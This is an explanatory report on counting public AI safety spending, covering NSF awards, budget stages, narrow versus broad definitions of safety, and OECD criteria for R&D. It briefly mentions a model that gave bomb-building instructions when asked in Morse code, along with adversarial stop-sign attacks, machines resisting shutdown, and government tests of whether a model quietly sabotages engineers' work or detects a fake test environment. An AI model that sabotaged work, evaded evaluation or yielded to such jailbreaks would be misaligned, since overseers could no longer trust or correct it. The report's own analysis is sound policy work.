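# Classifying government grants and programs as AI safety research

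## What has to be decided before public AI safety spending can be counted?

Governments pay for research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) through grants and contracts to universities and companies, and through their own institutes and computing centres. A tally of this spending can be built from awards (single grants, contracts or cooperative agreements with a named recipient), programs (funding lines under which an agency makes many awards), or whole budgets, but it always needs a rule for what to include. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that sets standards for research statistics, concluded in *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* that no comprehensive method exists for comparing AI research funding across countries and agencies. Safety research is a smaller part of that funding, and its boundaries are less certain than those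 of AI research overall.

Whether a project at North Carolina State University counts as AI safety research depends on the classification rule. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is funding the project to develop machine learning systems that keep working when someone attacks them. The abstract in NSF's *Robust Machine Learning in the Realistic Open World* gives the example of a small sticker on a stop sign, which could cause a self-driving car to read it as a speed limit sign. The award runs from July 2025 to June 2030, and NSF estimates its total at $599,991.

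Some funders and analysts would call this safety research. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's research agency, used the same stop sign to introduce a program against deception of AI systems, and called the problem an "acute safety challenge". *Trust Issues*, an analysis of NSF awards from 2018 to 2022 by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, has a category named "robustness/safety". The North Carolina project fits this category, which includes work on adversarial inputs, meaning inputs that someone has altered to fool a system.

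However, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the call for proposals for a safety program, excluded research on securing learning systems against adversaries. By that standard, the North Carolina project is security work and doesn't count. An analyst interested only in catastrophes would probably exclude it too, since misread road signs cause crashes one at a time, although one can argue that methods for resisting tampered inputs will also make it harder to trick a powerful model into helping with a weapon. Depending on its rule, a tally can correctly count $599,991 or nothing for the award, and the way public money moves makes several amounts in between possible.

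### From a budget to an award

In the United States, grant funding begins with an appropriations act, in which Congress gives an agency budget authority. The Congressional Budget Office defines budget authority as the amount of money available to a federal agency for a specific purpose. The agency divides the money among programs, which publish calls for proposals. Reviewers judge the proposals, and the agency makes awards. Each award creates an obligation, a legally binding commitment to pay. The agency then makes outlays, the payments that settle the obligation, which for a research grant can be years later. If the agency does not obligate the money within the period the law allows, often one year or several, the authority lapses.

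Money that Congress appropriates can be held up before agencies award it, as happened at NSF in 2026. In January President Trump signed a law that funded many science agencies through September, after Congress rejected the deep cuts the White House wanted (Zhang 2026). NSF's budget fell by only 3 percent, according to Physics Today (2026), yet by the start of September the agency had made 31 percent fewer grants in the physical sciences than its average by that point in 2000–24. FYI (2026), a science policy news service, relayed a report in *Nature* that NSF planned 46 percent fewer grants for the year than its 2021–24 average, mainly because the White House was withholding $1 billion. The Association of American Universities (AAU 2026) cited NSF obligations of $2.2 billion by early July, compared with $2.7 billion at the same point a year before. These figures cover all of NSF or its physical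 sciences, and AI safety funding may have changed differently. Still, an estimate of 2026 spending based on the appropriation alone would have missed the drop.

Other countries have their own budget procedures, which the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international standard for defining and measuring research and development (R&D), reduces to seven stages: forecasts, budget forecasts, budget proposals, initial appropriations, final appropriations, obligations and expenditures. The first four describe intentions. For final statistics, the OECD suggests using final appropriations and advises against using obligations or expenditures. An analyst who works from a database of grants is counting obligations, so the resulting total would differ from one based on final appropriations for the same country and year, even if both used the same definition of safety. The OECD does not require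 everyone to use the same budget concept, but it asks whoever compiles a total to use one concept throughout.

### Announced, annual and spent money

In February 2023, NSF announced $20 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the program with the exclusion for security work, with $10 million for each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024. (A US fiscal year runs from October to September and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends.) An analyst who compares the $20 million with another agency's annual budget doubles the program's annual funding, and one who adds the announced total to the two annual amounts gets $40 million for a $20 million program.

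Later announcements increase the risk of double counting. In June 2024 (the date is from Cooper 2024), NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects under the program, which came out of the same $20 million. Open Philanthropy, a private funder and NSF's partner in the program, had recommended a $5 million grant to NSF to pass on to researchers. Adding the three figures makes the program appear to have cost $35.9 million. The private $5 million is most naturally read as part of the $20 million, in which case taxpayers supplied at most $15 million. The OECD has a rule for a similar situation. If a government institute has a budget of 10 million and expects 3 million of it from outside research contracts, statisticians should count 7 million.

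Researchers then spend the money over several years. NSF allowed up to three years for the smaller projects, of up to $800,000 each, and up to four years for the larger ones, of up to $1.5 million each. If the recipients of the $10.9 million spend it evenly over three or four years, they spend between $2.7 million and $3.6 million a year.

The legal form of a grant also changes when its cost appears. As the agency explains in NSF's *Standard and Continuing Grants*, with a standard grant it agrees to a set level of support for the whole of a set period. With a continuing grant it agrees to an initial period, usually a year, and states an intention to continue if funds are available and the results deserve it. The North Carolina award is a continuing grant, and NSF has so far obligated $331,063 of the estimated $599,991. The same award can therefore enter a tally in at least three ways:

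| Basis | Amount |
|---|---|
| Estimated total over the life of the award | $599,991 |
| Money obligated so far | $331,063 |
| Estimated total spread over five years | about $120,000 a year |

When an agency changes its mix of the two forms, its yearly figures become harder to compare. The news aggregator Briefly summarised an analysis by the journal *Science*, which found that NSF committed about $8.17 billion in fiscal year 2025, much the same as in 2024, while new research grants fell from 11,000 to about 8,800 and new continuing grants from 2,600 to 1,100. NSF was paying more of its multi-year awards up front, which budget specialists call forward funding. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks federal grants, accepts that forward funding can be prudent but argues that the sudden shift cut the number of awards while keeping up the appearance of equal spending, and suspects that the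 administration intended this. Whatever the intent, a count of dollars obligated would miss the fall in new grants.

NSF lets partner institutions file their parts of a joint proposal separately, so one project can appear in a database as several awards. The 11 projects that NSF announced in 2024 name universities or institutes 18 times in total, with Berkeley, Illinois and Pennsylvania each appearing twice, so they may appear as up to 18 awards. An analyst who assigns the whole project's cost to each record will count some of the money two or three times.

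### Safety, trustworthiness and capability

The terms in this field overlap, and funders use them inconsistently. The narrow definition of AI safety research covers work on severe risks from advanced AI, such as loss of human control over a system or catastrophic misuse of it. The broad definition covers work on any harm or failure of AI systems, including those severe risks as well as bias, loss of privacy and poor robustness (a tendency to fail in unfamiliar or hostile conditions).

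A single program can draw on both the narrow and the broad vocabulary of AI safety. Open Philanthropy filed its grant to NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program under "potential risks from advanced AI", a category from the narrow vocabulary. One project NSF chose concerns electric power systems during rare events, and another, at Harvard, seeks mathematical assurance that generative AI will not stray from its intended behaviour. The undesirable behaviours listed in NSF's call ranged from ordinary prediction errors to "competently achieving unintended objectives", a worry close to the centre of the narrow definition.

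Trustworthy AI means AI with the properties that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists: valid and reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable, privacy-enhanced and fair. Safety is one of several properties, and analysts disagree about whether to count programs with this label as AI safety spending. Responsible AI is a looser label for developing and using AI with attention to ethics, law and social effects. The Federation of American Scientists noted that "responsible AI", "safe AI" and "trustworthy AI" all lack precise definitions, although the US government uses such terms to describe its research strategy.

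Capability research is work meant to make AI systems perform tasks better or perform new ones. The federation's analysts also put general resources, such as university computing clusters, in this category. Capability research can be hard to separate from safety research because a more accurate system may also be safer. In its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, NSF therefore turned away proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better scores on ordinary performance measures.

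### The decisions in every tally

Choosing a definition settles what "safety" covers, but five more decisions remain. Analysts who don't consider them still make them implicitly when they choose a database or a search term.

One decision is which activities count as research. Governments also test AI models, write standards and buy systems, and some of this spending is in the same budget lines as research. The OECD tells statisticians to take particular care with budget items under headings such as "science and technology activities" or "development contracts", and to check how much R&D they contain. Counting a safety institute's whole budget as research spending skips that check.

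Analysts need a rule for counting awards that have several aims. The North Carolina project, for example, includes teaching and public outreach alongside its technical work. Analysts can use a primary-purpose rule, counting an award in full if its main aim is safety and excluding it otherwise. They can also apportion the award, counting only a fraction of it, but then they need a basis for choosing the fraction.

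Governments also provide in-kind support, meaning computing time, model access, data or staff time instead of money. A tally of cash awards counts this support as zero, and including it requires someone to estimate its monetary value.

The total depends heavily on how an analyst finds the awards. The Federation of American Scientists found that NSF's dedicated programs on trustworthy AI received around $20 million a year, about 2.5 percent of the nearly $800 million for AI research. When its analysts read a sample of award abstracts from NSF's computer science directorate, they estimated that 10 to 15 percent of the directorate's AI funding went to trustworthy AI. The two percentages have somewhat different bases, but most of the gap probably comes from relevant work funded outside the dedicated programs.

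Research on tampered inputs is scattered across NSF programs. North Carolina State's award comes from the program for early-career faculty. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a similar project from 2018 to 2021. Its public project page, CPS-VO's *Towards Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, lists it under Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, a cybersecurity program for which NSF announced $78.2 million and more than 225 new projects in 2018. The $1 million award described in Purdue University's *NSF Supports $1M to Advance Adversarial Robustness in the Real World* (2021) came through a third program, which draws on mathematical expertise. A list of AI safety programs would miss all three awards. A search for the word "safety" might miss some of this research too. For example, the abstract of NSF's *Statistical Understanding of Adversarial Training in Neural Networks*, a $180,000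 award on the same problem, opens with reliability, robustness and trustworthiness.

The remaining decision is which years and funders to include. The OECD counted AI-related funding of all kinds from 13 funding bodies and streams and found that it grew from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. Some of those bodies had no data for the earlier years, so part of the growth came only from better coverage. Without four of them, the total rose from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018. DARPA was not among the 13, so any safety tally that started from the same list would miss its program against deception.

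### Who uses the figures

Legislators decide appropriations, so a spending figure helps them most when it uses the same basis as the budget they are considering. The Congressional Research Service report *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) covers the agency's appropriations and funding history. To compare a tally of AI safety spending with that history, a legislator would need to know whether the tally includes appropriations, obligations or multi-year announcements.

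Funders use such figures to judge the balance of their funding, and outsiders use them to argue for changing it. The Federation of American Scientists followed its estimate of 10 to 15 percent with a recommendation that NSF create more programs for trustworthy AI and make them a significant share of its AI budget. It also asked readers to treat the estimate cautiously because sorting the grants had depended on individual judgment.

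*$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave the full two-year total for the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. A researcher choosing a field or applying for a grant would find it more useful to know that, according to the call for proposals, NSF expected to make about nine awards a year.

An advocate who believes that governments neglect the gravest risks will lean towards the narrow definition and money already spent, while one who believes that governments are doing plenty will lean towards the broad definition and announced totals. For this program, the first could truthfully cite the roughly $3 million a year that its 11 announced projects have to spend, and the second could truthfully cite $20 million.

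## Do trustworthy and responsible AI programs count as AI safety research?

Programs with "trustworthy AI" or "responsible AI" in their names fund some research that almost anyone would count as AI safety and some that only the broad definition covers. A program's name does not show which kind it funds, because people disagree about how the terms "trustworthy", "responsible" and "safe" relate. NIST treats safety as one of several properties of trustworthy AI, so a program on trustworthy AI could fund no safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses "safe" to mean trustworthy, reliable and secure, which makes all research on trustworthiness safety research. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses "responsible AI" as a wider term that includes both safety research and ethics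 research.

Including trustworthy AI programs can greatly increase an estimate of safety research funding. The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) started in May 2023 with a $20 million award from NSF and NIST. NSF announced a total of $20 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, its dedicated safety program, so adding TRAILS to that program doubles the sum.

### Where analysts draw the line

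Analysts who hold the narrow position count research on risks from advanced AI as AI safety research, especially research on existential risks (those that threaten human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation). They leave out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on employment. Open Philanthropy's category for its grant to NSF has roughly this scope.

Their best argument is that companies are more likely to neglect research on disasters than work on ordinary product failures. A carmaker already has reason to stop its cars from misreading signs, because it pays for crashes and loses customers. A company has much less reason to fund research on a disaster that would mostly harm other people. If public money is supposed to fill that gap, a spending total that combines both kinds of work cannot show whether it does. Song and colleagues repeat a related point from the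 International AI Safety Report, which 33 governments back, that a society that waits for clear evidence of a new risk may be unprepared when the risk arises, although early measures can also turn out to be unnecessary.

The same method can prevent harms of very different severity. Software that recognises when a model is given unfamiliar data could protect hospital patients today and keep a much more powerful system within its limits later. An analyst who counts this research only when researchers mention the later use is partly measuring how they describe their work.

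Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue for the broad position in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two academic databases for papers up to November 2023 that combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected to 11 influential works, screened a total of 2,783 and kept 383. They labelled each paper with one or more risks it addressed. The largest group, noise and outliers (faulty or unusual data), had 110 papers, and adversarial attacks had 49. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, had 20, including the papers that discuss existential risk directly.

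The two authors conclude from this that AI safety continues the older work of making aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants safe. They argue that tying the term to existential risk may exclude researchers with other approaches, mislead the public and provoke resistance from people who doubt predictions of such risk. They do not want existential risk dropped from the field.

The counts are weaker evidence than they look. "Robust" was one of the search words, and in machine learning it often means only that a method stays accurate when the data is messy, so the search was likely to turn up a large group of papers on noise and outliers. "Fair" and "private" were not search words, so the review is better evidence for a definition that includes engineering reliability than for one that includes fairness. By its own account, the review mostly left out preprints and online forums, where many safety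 researchers first publish. A defender of the narrow position can also accept every number and reply that the usual meaning of a word doesn't decide what a legislator needs to know.

Other analysts look at what researchers do rather than why they do it. The Federation of American Scientists came close to this approach when its staff sorted NSF abstracts by topic. NSF used it in part when it screened proposals for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Applicants had to explain in plain language what safety meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and plan how to test it. NSF warned that it would return proposals lacking these sections without review, whatever their purpose.

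Sorting research by its technical content gives identical algorithms the same classification and includes useful work by people who don't call themselves safety researchers. But the same technique can serve very different purposes. A filter that stops a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent can, with other training data, stop it from criticising a government. Sorting by content also requires a list of techniques that count as safety research, which reopens the disagreement between narrow and broad definitions.

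### Motive, content and effect

Whichever definition analysts choose, they need a test for whether an award meets it. They can judge the award by its stated motive (the purpose the funder or the researchers give), its technical content (what the researchers will do), or its expected effect on risk (whether the results will probably make harm rarer or less severe).

Stated motive is the easiest test to apply because an abstract usually contains one, but an award can have several. NSF presented its first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards as helping AI advance "hand in hand with user safety", while Open Philanthropy supported the same program because of risks from advanced AI. Under the narrow definition, the same project counts as AI safety research only if it is judged by Open Philanthropy's motive. Applicants also know what funders like to read and can easily add a sentence about catastrophe.

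Public money can also support safety research under an unrelated heading. The 2025 review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh received some of its support from a British doctoral training centre in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, funds the centre. An analyst who classified the centre by its purpose would count all its money as language research.

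Technical content takes more expertise to judge, but a second reader can check the result against the proposal or the published papers. Expected effect is harder to check, though it is probably what most readers of a safety figure care about. The analyst has to predict which dangers will arise, whether the research will help against them, and whether someone else would have done it anyway. Song and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report as saying that some experts find loss of control within the next several years implausible, while others think it likely. Two careful analysts who differ on that point would classify the same award differently, and they could not settle their disagreement from the award record.

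The tests of content, motive and effect can give different results for ordinary grants. If a university wins a grant to design computer chips that report which programs are running on them, and its application mentions only accurate billing, the grant fails on motive. It passes on content, and perhaps on effect, because Song and colleagues include such hardware among the tools for monitoring AI. A proposal that opens with human extinction but then sets out to raise a model's scores on standard tasks passes only on motive. North Carolina State's project on tampered inputs fails the narrow definition because of its motive, and it passes on content only if the analyst's list of techniques includes defences against attack.

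Content is the best main test for a tally that others must be able to reproduce. The analyst should also record the kind of system, because a supervision method bears more directly on severe risks when it is applied to a general-purpose model than to a crop sprayer. Stated motive can help with borderline awards if the analyst notes whose motive it is. Estimates of effect are worth making, but they should go in a separate column with their assumptions stated.

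### The Singapore list and the divide behind it

An analyst who wants a list of safety topics could start with the Singapore Consensus. A committee of eight researchers drafted it, and more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it at a conference in April 2025. The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, members of several government safety institutes, and academics from China and the United States.

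Song and colleagues divide AI safety research into assessing risks, developing systems that behave as their designers specified, and controlling systems after release. They cover technical research but not policy, and deal mainly with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks. They describe this research as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". They note that researchers use many incompatible definitions, and don't claim that theirs are better.

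The resulting list fits neither of the main definitions. It is wider than the narrow definition, covering problems from chatbots that state falsehoods to machines that resist being switched off. But it has no sections on fairness or privacy. Inequality and privacy appear mainly among the effects of AI use that researchers should measure, along with effects on jobs and mental health. The list includes resistance to tampered inputs, but its focus on general-purpose AI excludes much of the work on road signs.

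The absence of a fairness section probably reflects a split between research communities, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured in a 2026 study. They collected 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, most of the latter from laboratories and individual researchers known for safety work. The safety papers contained almost no participatory research, in which people affected by a system help study or design it, and no methods for reducing bias. The ethics papers did not cover monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Both groups worked on explaining how models reach decisions, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use.

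Agreement is hard partly because the label brings resources. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the two camps as competing for funding and public attention. If a government creates a budget for AI safety, researchers who study algorithmic bias and those who study loss of control both stand to gain or lose from the definition, so neither group is a neutral judge. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe a habit of politely dividing the work, with one group taking fairness and the other alignment, without asking how the two interact. A shared list with no fairness section could result from such an arrangement, although the organisers may have included only topics on which the participants agreed.

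The study probably overstates the gap. One of the two ethics conferences has fairness in its name, and the authors chose many of the safety papers by laboratory, so some of the difference comes from how the papers were selected. One author assigned all the categories, using only titles and abstracts. The texts of the two groups have grown more alike over the years, with safety papers moving towards ethics papers. The authors warn that AI writing tools may explain some of the recent convergence by making scientific prose more uniform.

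### Seven research areas

All seven areas below meet the broad definition. Robustness has two rows because NSF treated its two forms differently.

| Area | Singapore Consensus | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | Yes | Yes | Mainly for powerful, general systems |
| Robustness to attack | Yes | No | Mainly for powerful, general systems |
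| Interpretability | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Fairness | As an effect to measure | Not a stated aim | Rarely |
| Privacy-preserving learning | As an effect to measure | Not a stated aim | Rarely |
| Formal verification | Yes | Yes | If it can extend to advanced systems |
| Alignment | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Misuse prevention | Yes | Mostly no | Yes, for catastrophic misuse |

NSF accepted robustness proposals about accidental changes to a system's inputs but turned away those about attackers, perhaps because its cybersecurity program already funded work on attacks. On the narrow definition, whether the changes are accidental or deliberate matters less than what kind of system is being studied. Song and colleagues argue that even a future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would pose a negligible risk of loss of control, because it could only drive. By that reasoning, research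 on making vehicles robust counts as AI safety in the narrow sense only if its methods carry over to more general systems. Robustness research on chatbots has a stronger claim. One model gave bomb-building instructions to users who asked in Morse code, and nobody discovered this until after its release.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's output. Some of it looks for the parts of a neural network that correspond to harmful concepts such as deception, so that engineers can detect or change them. Narrow tallies usually include this work because behaviour in tests may not reveal what a system would do elsewhere. The broad definition also covers explanations for people affected by a decision. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, ethics researchers mainly want explanations so that someone can be held to account when a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent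 the failure.

The usual objection to counting interpretability as safety research is that understanding a model also helps engineers make it more capable. In its call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NSF asked both for ways to find unexpected behaviour in a model's internal logic and for ways to improve performance by changing that logic. Some people who worry about advanced AI argue that interpretability may even increase the danger, because a system that is easier to steer is more useful, so companies will build more of it.

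This objection is partly right, but many safety techniques also make a product more useful, just as better brakes allow trains to run faster. A rule that excluded all of them would leave little to count. Analysts can instead classify an award by how its researchers measure success. If they report the hidden faults they found, it counts as safety research, and if they report higher scores on ordinary tasks, it counts as capability research. Some will report both, so the analyst also needs a way to divide an award.

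Fairness research studies systems that serve some groups worse than others, such as medical software that misses a disease more often in one ethnic group. Analysts with a narrow definition of AI safety exclude it because the harm, however widespread, is not catastrophic. One can reply that a prejudiced model and a model with a hidden goal have the same fault, since each has learned something its designers did not intend. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that both communities use autoencoders, neural networks that can pick out patterns in another model's internal signals. Ethics researchers used them to study bias, and safety researchers used them to find concepts that people can understand. An analyst might put these two projects together when classifying by content, but would separate them when classifying by stated motive.

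Privacy-preserving learning includes differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no one person's record has much influence on a result, and federated learning, which trains a model without gathering everyone's data in one place. Neither does much about catastrophic risk, so narrow counts of AI safety research leave them out. Machine unlearning is harder to classify. Researchers can use it to remove the influence of a person's records from a model, but Song and colleagues also include it among the ways to remove risky knowledge. Putting all unlearning work in one category would therefore either leave out research on severe risks or include a good deal of data protection.

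With formal verification, researchers try to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification. Such a proof is a complete guarantee only under its stated assumptions. Funders with different ideas of safety readily accept this work as safety research, and NSF required applicants to support any claim of safety with rigorous evidence, either mathematical proof or analysis backed by experiments. Its effect on severe risks is much less certain. Song and colleagues concede that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. A proof about a drone's controller therefore easily qualifies as safety research by its subject matter, but its contribution to controlling a future general-purpose agent depends on progress that nobody has yet made.

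Alignment is the area closest to the centre of the narrow definition. Researchers originally used the word for making an AI system's goals and values match those that people intend, but scientists don't know what goals or values current systems have, if any. Song and colleagues write that, in practice, much of the research aims at "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". That description also covers teaching a chatbot to follow instructions, which makes it a better product. Learning human values and preferences is perhaps the most striking overlap Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found between ethics and safety. An award for training a model on human ratings could be ethics research, alignment or product development, and the analyst would have to find out what the ratings were about.

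Whether misuse prevention counts as AI safety research depends on the size of the harm. Narrow tallies include research that makes it harder to get help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, while broad ones add work on fraud and faked videos. Song and colleagues' list of misuse prevention work includes ways to spot malicious users, stop people from removing safeguards from downloadable models, and prevent unwanted distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate an existing one. Research on preventing distillation can keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it also protects a company's investment from its competitors, so a public award for it could qualify as safety research by its content while mainly serving a commercial interest.

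### What the programs pay for

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program fits the broad definition in both motive and content. According to Federal News Network, NSF wanted to apply the safety principles used for bridges and airplanes to software. Michael Littman of NSF described the problem as keeping software safe while it adapts to new data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh defend a similar view of safety as ordinary engineering.

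Only some of the program's projects count under the narrow definition. Most of the first 11 projects NSF announced concern robots, vehicles, power systems or learning methods for autonomous machines. Princeton researchers proposed a supervisor that would monitor a robot's actions and intervene when needed, and a University of Virginia team planned to test self-driving software against rare but realistic situations. Only two projects clearly concern generative AI: Harvard's, and one at UCLA and Illinois whose aims include preventing discrimination and aligning AI with human values. If the 11 projects shared the $10.9 million equally, those two would account for about $2 million. Analysts who use the narrow definition sometimes include the whole program anyway, presumably because Open Philanthropy was involved.

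Even under a broad definition, some projects may not count. In their 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded papers about a single field of application, such as safe AI for electrical grids. NSF's project at Virginia Tech and Berkeley focuses mainly on power systems, so the same rule might exclude it, although some of its methods could be useful elsewhere.

The private funders, Open Philanthropy and its partner, the Good Ventures Foundation, could observe the review of proposals and read anonymized reviewer comments, but NSF made the decisions. The funders' employees could not take part in proposals. NSF required every recipient to acknowledge both public and private support, so the acknowledgements do not show which awards taxpayers funded and which the private funders did. An analyst who wants only the public share has to assume a split. If NSF spread the private $5 million evenly over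 the $20 million program, the public share of the $10.9 million is about $8.2 million.

NSF has also funded trustworthy AI through its cybersecurity budget. EnterpriseTech's *NSF Funds Cybersecurity, Trusted AI Research* (2018) describes a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning that was to receive $10 million over five years from the Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace initiative. An analyst could classify the center as trustworthy AI based on its name or as cybersecurity based on the program that funds it. If its researchers mainly study attacks on AI systems, their work fits the Singapore list and the broad definition, but not the rules of NSF's later safety program.

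TRAILS, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society, funds a wider mix of projects. It awards seed grants, which are small grants for starting new research, to projects chosen for their connection to four aims: trustworthy algorithms, helping users make sense of AI, training future leaders, and inclusive governance. *TRAILS AI Institute Announces Second Round of Seed Funding* (2024), from the University of Maryland computing institute UMIACS, lists five grants worth $685,000 in total, on AI-generated health information, autonomous vehicles, educational disparities, social media in emergencies, and language models in academic work.

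The grants on vehicles and health information fit the broad definition, since a mistake in either could injure someone. The education grant, which deals with disparities by race and location, is harder to classify. It is fairness research if it tackles disparities that AI causes. If the researchers use AI to reduce disparities with other causes, it is an application of AI and not safety research under any of the definitions here. None of the five grants clearly fits a narrow definition. The institute's governance work would also fall outside the Singapore list, which leaves out policy research, and training future leaders may not be research at all. An analyst using a narrow definition would therefore probably count little or none of the TRAILS funding, and one using a broad definition should still hesitate before counting the full $20 million. If the institute pays for the seed grants out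 of that award, adding them to it would count $685,000 twice.

NSF's Fairness in AI program is easier to classify because its name identifies its subject, so analysts can include or exclude the whole program in most tallies. Two British programs, Responsible AI UK and Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, have less informative names. "Responsible" can describe a study of legal liability or a method for testing language models, and an autonomous system can be a warehouse robot or a software agent that acts online. For programs like these, the analyst has to read the individual awards and record what each team is doing and what kind of system it is working on.

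## Is government testing, evaluation and standards work research?

Only some government testing, evaluation and standards work is research. A government institute that invents a way to measure what an AI model can do is doing research under the usual international definition. Running an existing test on the latest model, helping to write a standard or briefing a minister usually doesn't qualify. The same salaried staff often do all of this work, so an analyst has no grant abstract to go by and has to find out how they spend their time.

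This question matters most for the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which both took their present names in 2025. The UK institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models, does its own research and gives grants to outside researchers. The US center, part of NIST, tests models, sometimes under voluntary agreements with their developers, and works on guidelines and standards.

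### Five criteria for research

The OECD defines R&D as creative and systematic work that increases the stock of knowledge or devises new applications of it. To qualify, an activity has to meet all five of the OECD's criteria, at least in principle.

To count as research, work must be novel, meaning that it aims at new findings. In business, copying or reverse-engineering what a competitor already knows doesn't qualify. Repeating an earlier experiment can qualify if the new team finds discrepancies.

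R&D must also be creative, which rules out routine changes and requires a researcher to take part. New methods for common tasks qualify, so developing a new way to process data is R&D even though processing data is not.

To count as R&D, a project must have an uncertain outcome, which means that nobody can say exactly at the start what it will find or how much time and money it will take. The OECD uses this criterion to distinguish prototypes that engineers build to find out whether a risky idea works, which are R&D, from those they build to get a legal certificate, which are not.

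The work must be systematic, with a plan, a budget, and records of the method and the result. Finally, it must be transferable or reproducible, so that other researchers can use the knowledge or repeat the work. Failed experiments meet this criterion, and secret ones can too, since the OECD accepts that companies protect their results and that national security sometimes restricts publication. A government study of whether a model could help someone build a weapon can therefore be R&D even if the government never publishes it.

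None of the criteria concerns safety, so an analyst also has to apply a definition of AI safety, whether narrow or broad. An activity has to meet both the criteria and the definition.

The OECD does not count maintaining national standards, calibrating instruments or routinely testing products as R&D, and it excludes routine tests even when research staff carry them out. In its chapter on government, it also excludes technical testing and standardisation from R&D totals. National statisticians use similar rules. Statistics Netherlands, for instance, lists measurements and routine checks among the activities that are not R&D. But the OECD does count the time that staff of a public testing laboratory spend devising new or much better test methods.

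### Six tasks of a government evaluator

The table applies the five criteria to work that government AI institutes and regulators do. The entries are judgements about typical cases.

| Task | Novel | Creative | Uncertain | Systematic | Transferable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a new test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | R&D |
| Building a test environment | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Borderline |
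| Running an established test on a new model | Rarely | Rarely | Only the score | Yes | Yes | Usually not R&D |
| Writing a standard | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Usually not R&D |
| Advising ministers | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely | Not R&D |
| Enforcing a law | No | No | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | Not R&D |

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a model would quietly sabotage the work of engineers who rely on it, and no accepted test exists. Its researchers must find a way to provoke the behaviour and distinguish it from ordinary mistakes, and they may not succeed. If they plan the work and record what they did, it meets all five criteria. The OECD similarly classifies keeping daily temperature records at weather stations as a standard procedure, but investigating new ways to measure temperature as R&D. Once the sabotage test works, applying it to every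 model is no longer research, even if the institute's staff and budget stay the same.

A test environment is the setting in which evaluators put a model, such as a simulated company network that it tries to break into. Much of the work of building one is programming, which the OECD counts as R&D only if the project depends on a scientific or technological advance and aims to resolve an uncertainty. Developing original security techniques can qualify, but adding features to a program or building something with existing tools does not. So an engineer who assembles a network from ordinary server software with well-known flaws is not doing R&D, but one who works out how to keep the model from detecting that the network is fake may well be.

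One environment can contain both kinds of work. For expensive first-of-a-kind facilities, such as a new type of power station, the OECD counts as research only the extra cost of their experimental nature. If an ordinary simulated network would have cost $1 million and the experimental parts added $300,000, the same approach would count $300,000 as research. If a company later borrows the environment to test its own product, the OECD treats the company as doing the research and the government as providing a service.

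Running an established test on a new model is harder to classify because it produces a new result. A routine blood test does too, but the OECD does not count it as R&D. The OECD does count a special program of blood tests for patients taking a new drug, which is part of an investigation rather than a check-up.

By that reasoning, an institute that runs its usual cyberattack tests on each model before release is doing routine testing. If it runs the same tests on 40 models to learn whether hacking skill rises steadily with the computing power used in training, it is doing research, and the cost of the test runs belongs in the total. The institute has to have that research purpose when it collects the data, because the OECD excludes data that an agency gathers for general purposes, even if researchers later use it.

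Evaluators can fairly object that few of their tests are as settled as a blood test. A model's score depends partly on how skilfully the testers prompt it and which tools they give it, so they may need to find new ways of drawing out a new model's abilities. The model may also do something the test's designers didn't anticipate. Working out what happened can then be research, although the routine test run that led to it still isn't. The OECD similarly counts "feedback" R&D, which is further research on technical problems that appear after a product has gone into production.

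Standards work is also only partly R&D. Working out how to measure the reliability of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) is R&D if nobody yet knows how. Agreeing on a standard's wording with companies and other governments, consulting the public and keeping the document up to date are not R&D. These activities probably take up most of the calendar time, though the R&D can cost more.

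Advice to ministers falls outside R&D when it directly supports a decision. The OECD excludes policy advice, legal advice and media relations, but includes research that gives decision makers a thorough knowledge of some social, economic or natural phenomenon. A two-page note on whether to ask a company to delay a release is advice, while a year-long study of how people become emotionally dependent on chatbots is likely to be research. The OECD sees a significant risk that organisations will report ordinary consultancy as R&D. To guard against this, an analyst can look at the expertise of the people involved, how they record what they learn and who checks the quality of the work.

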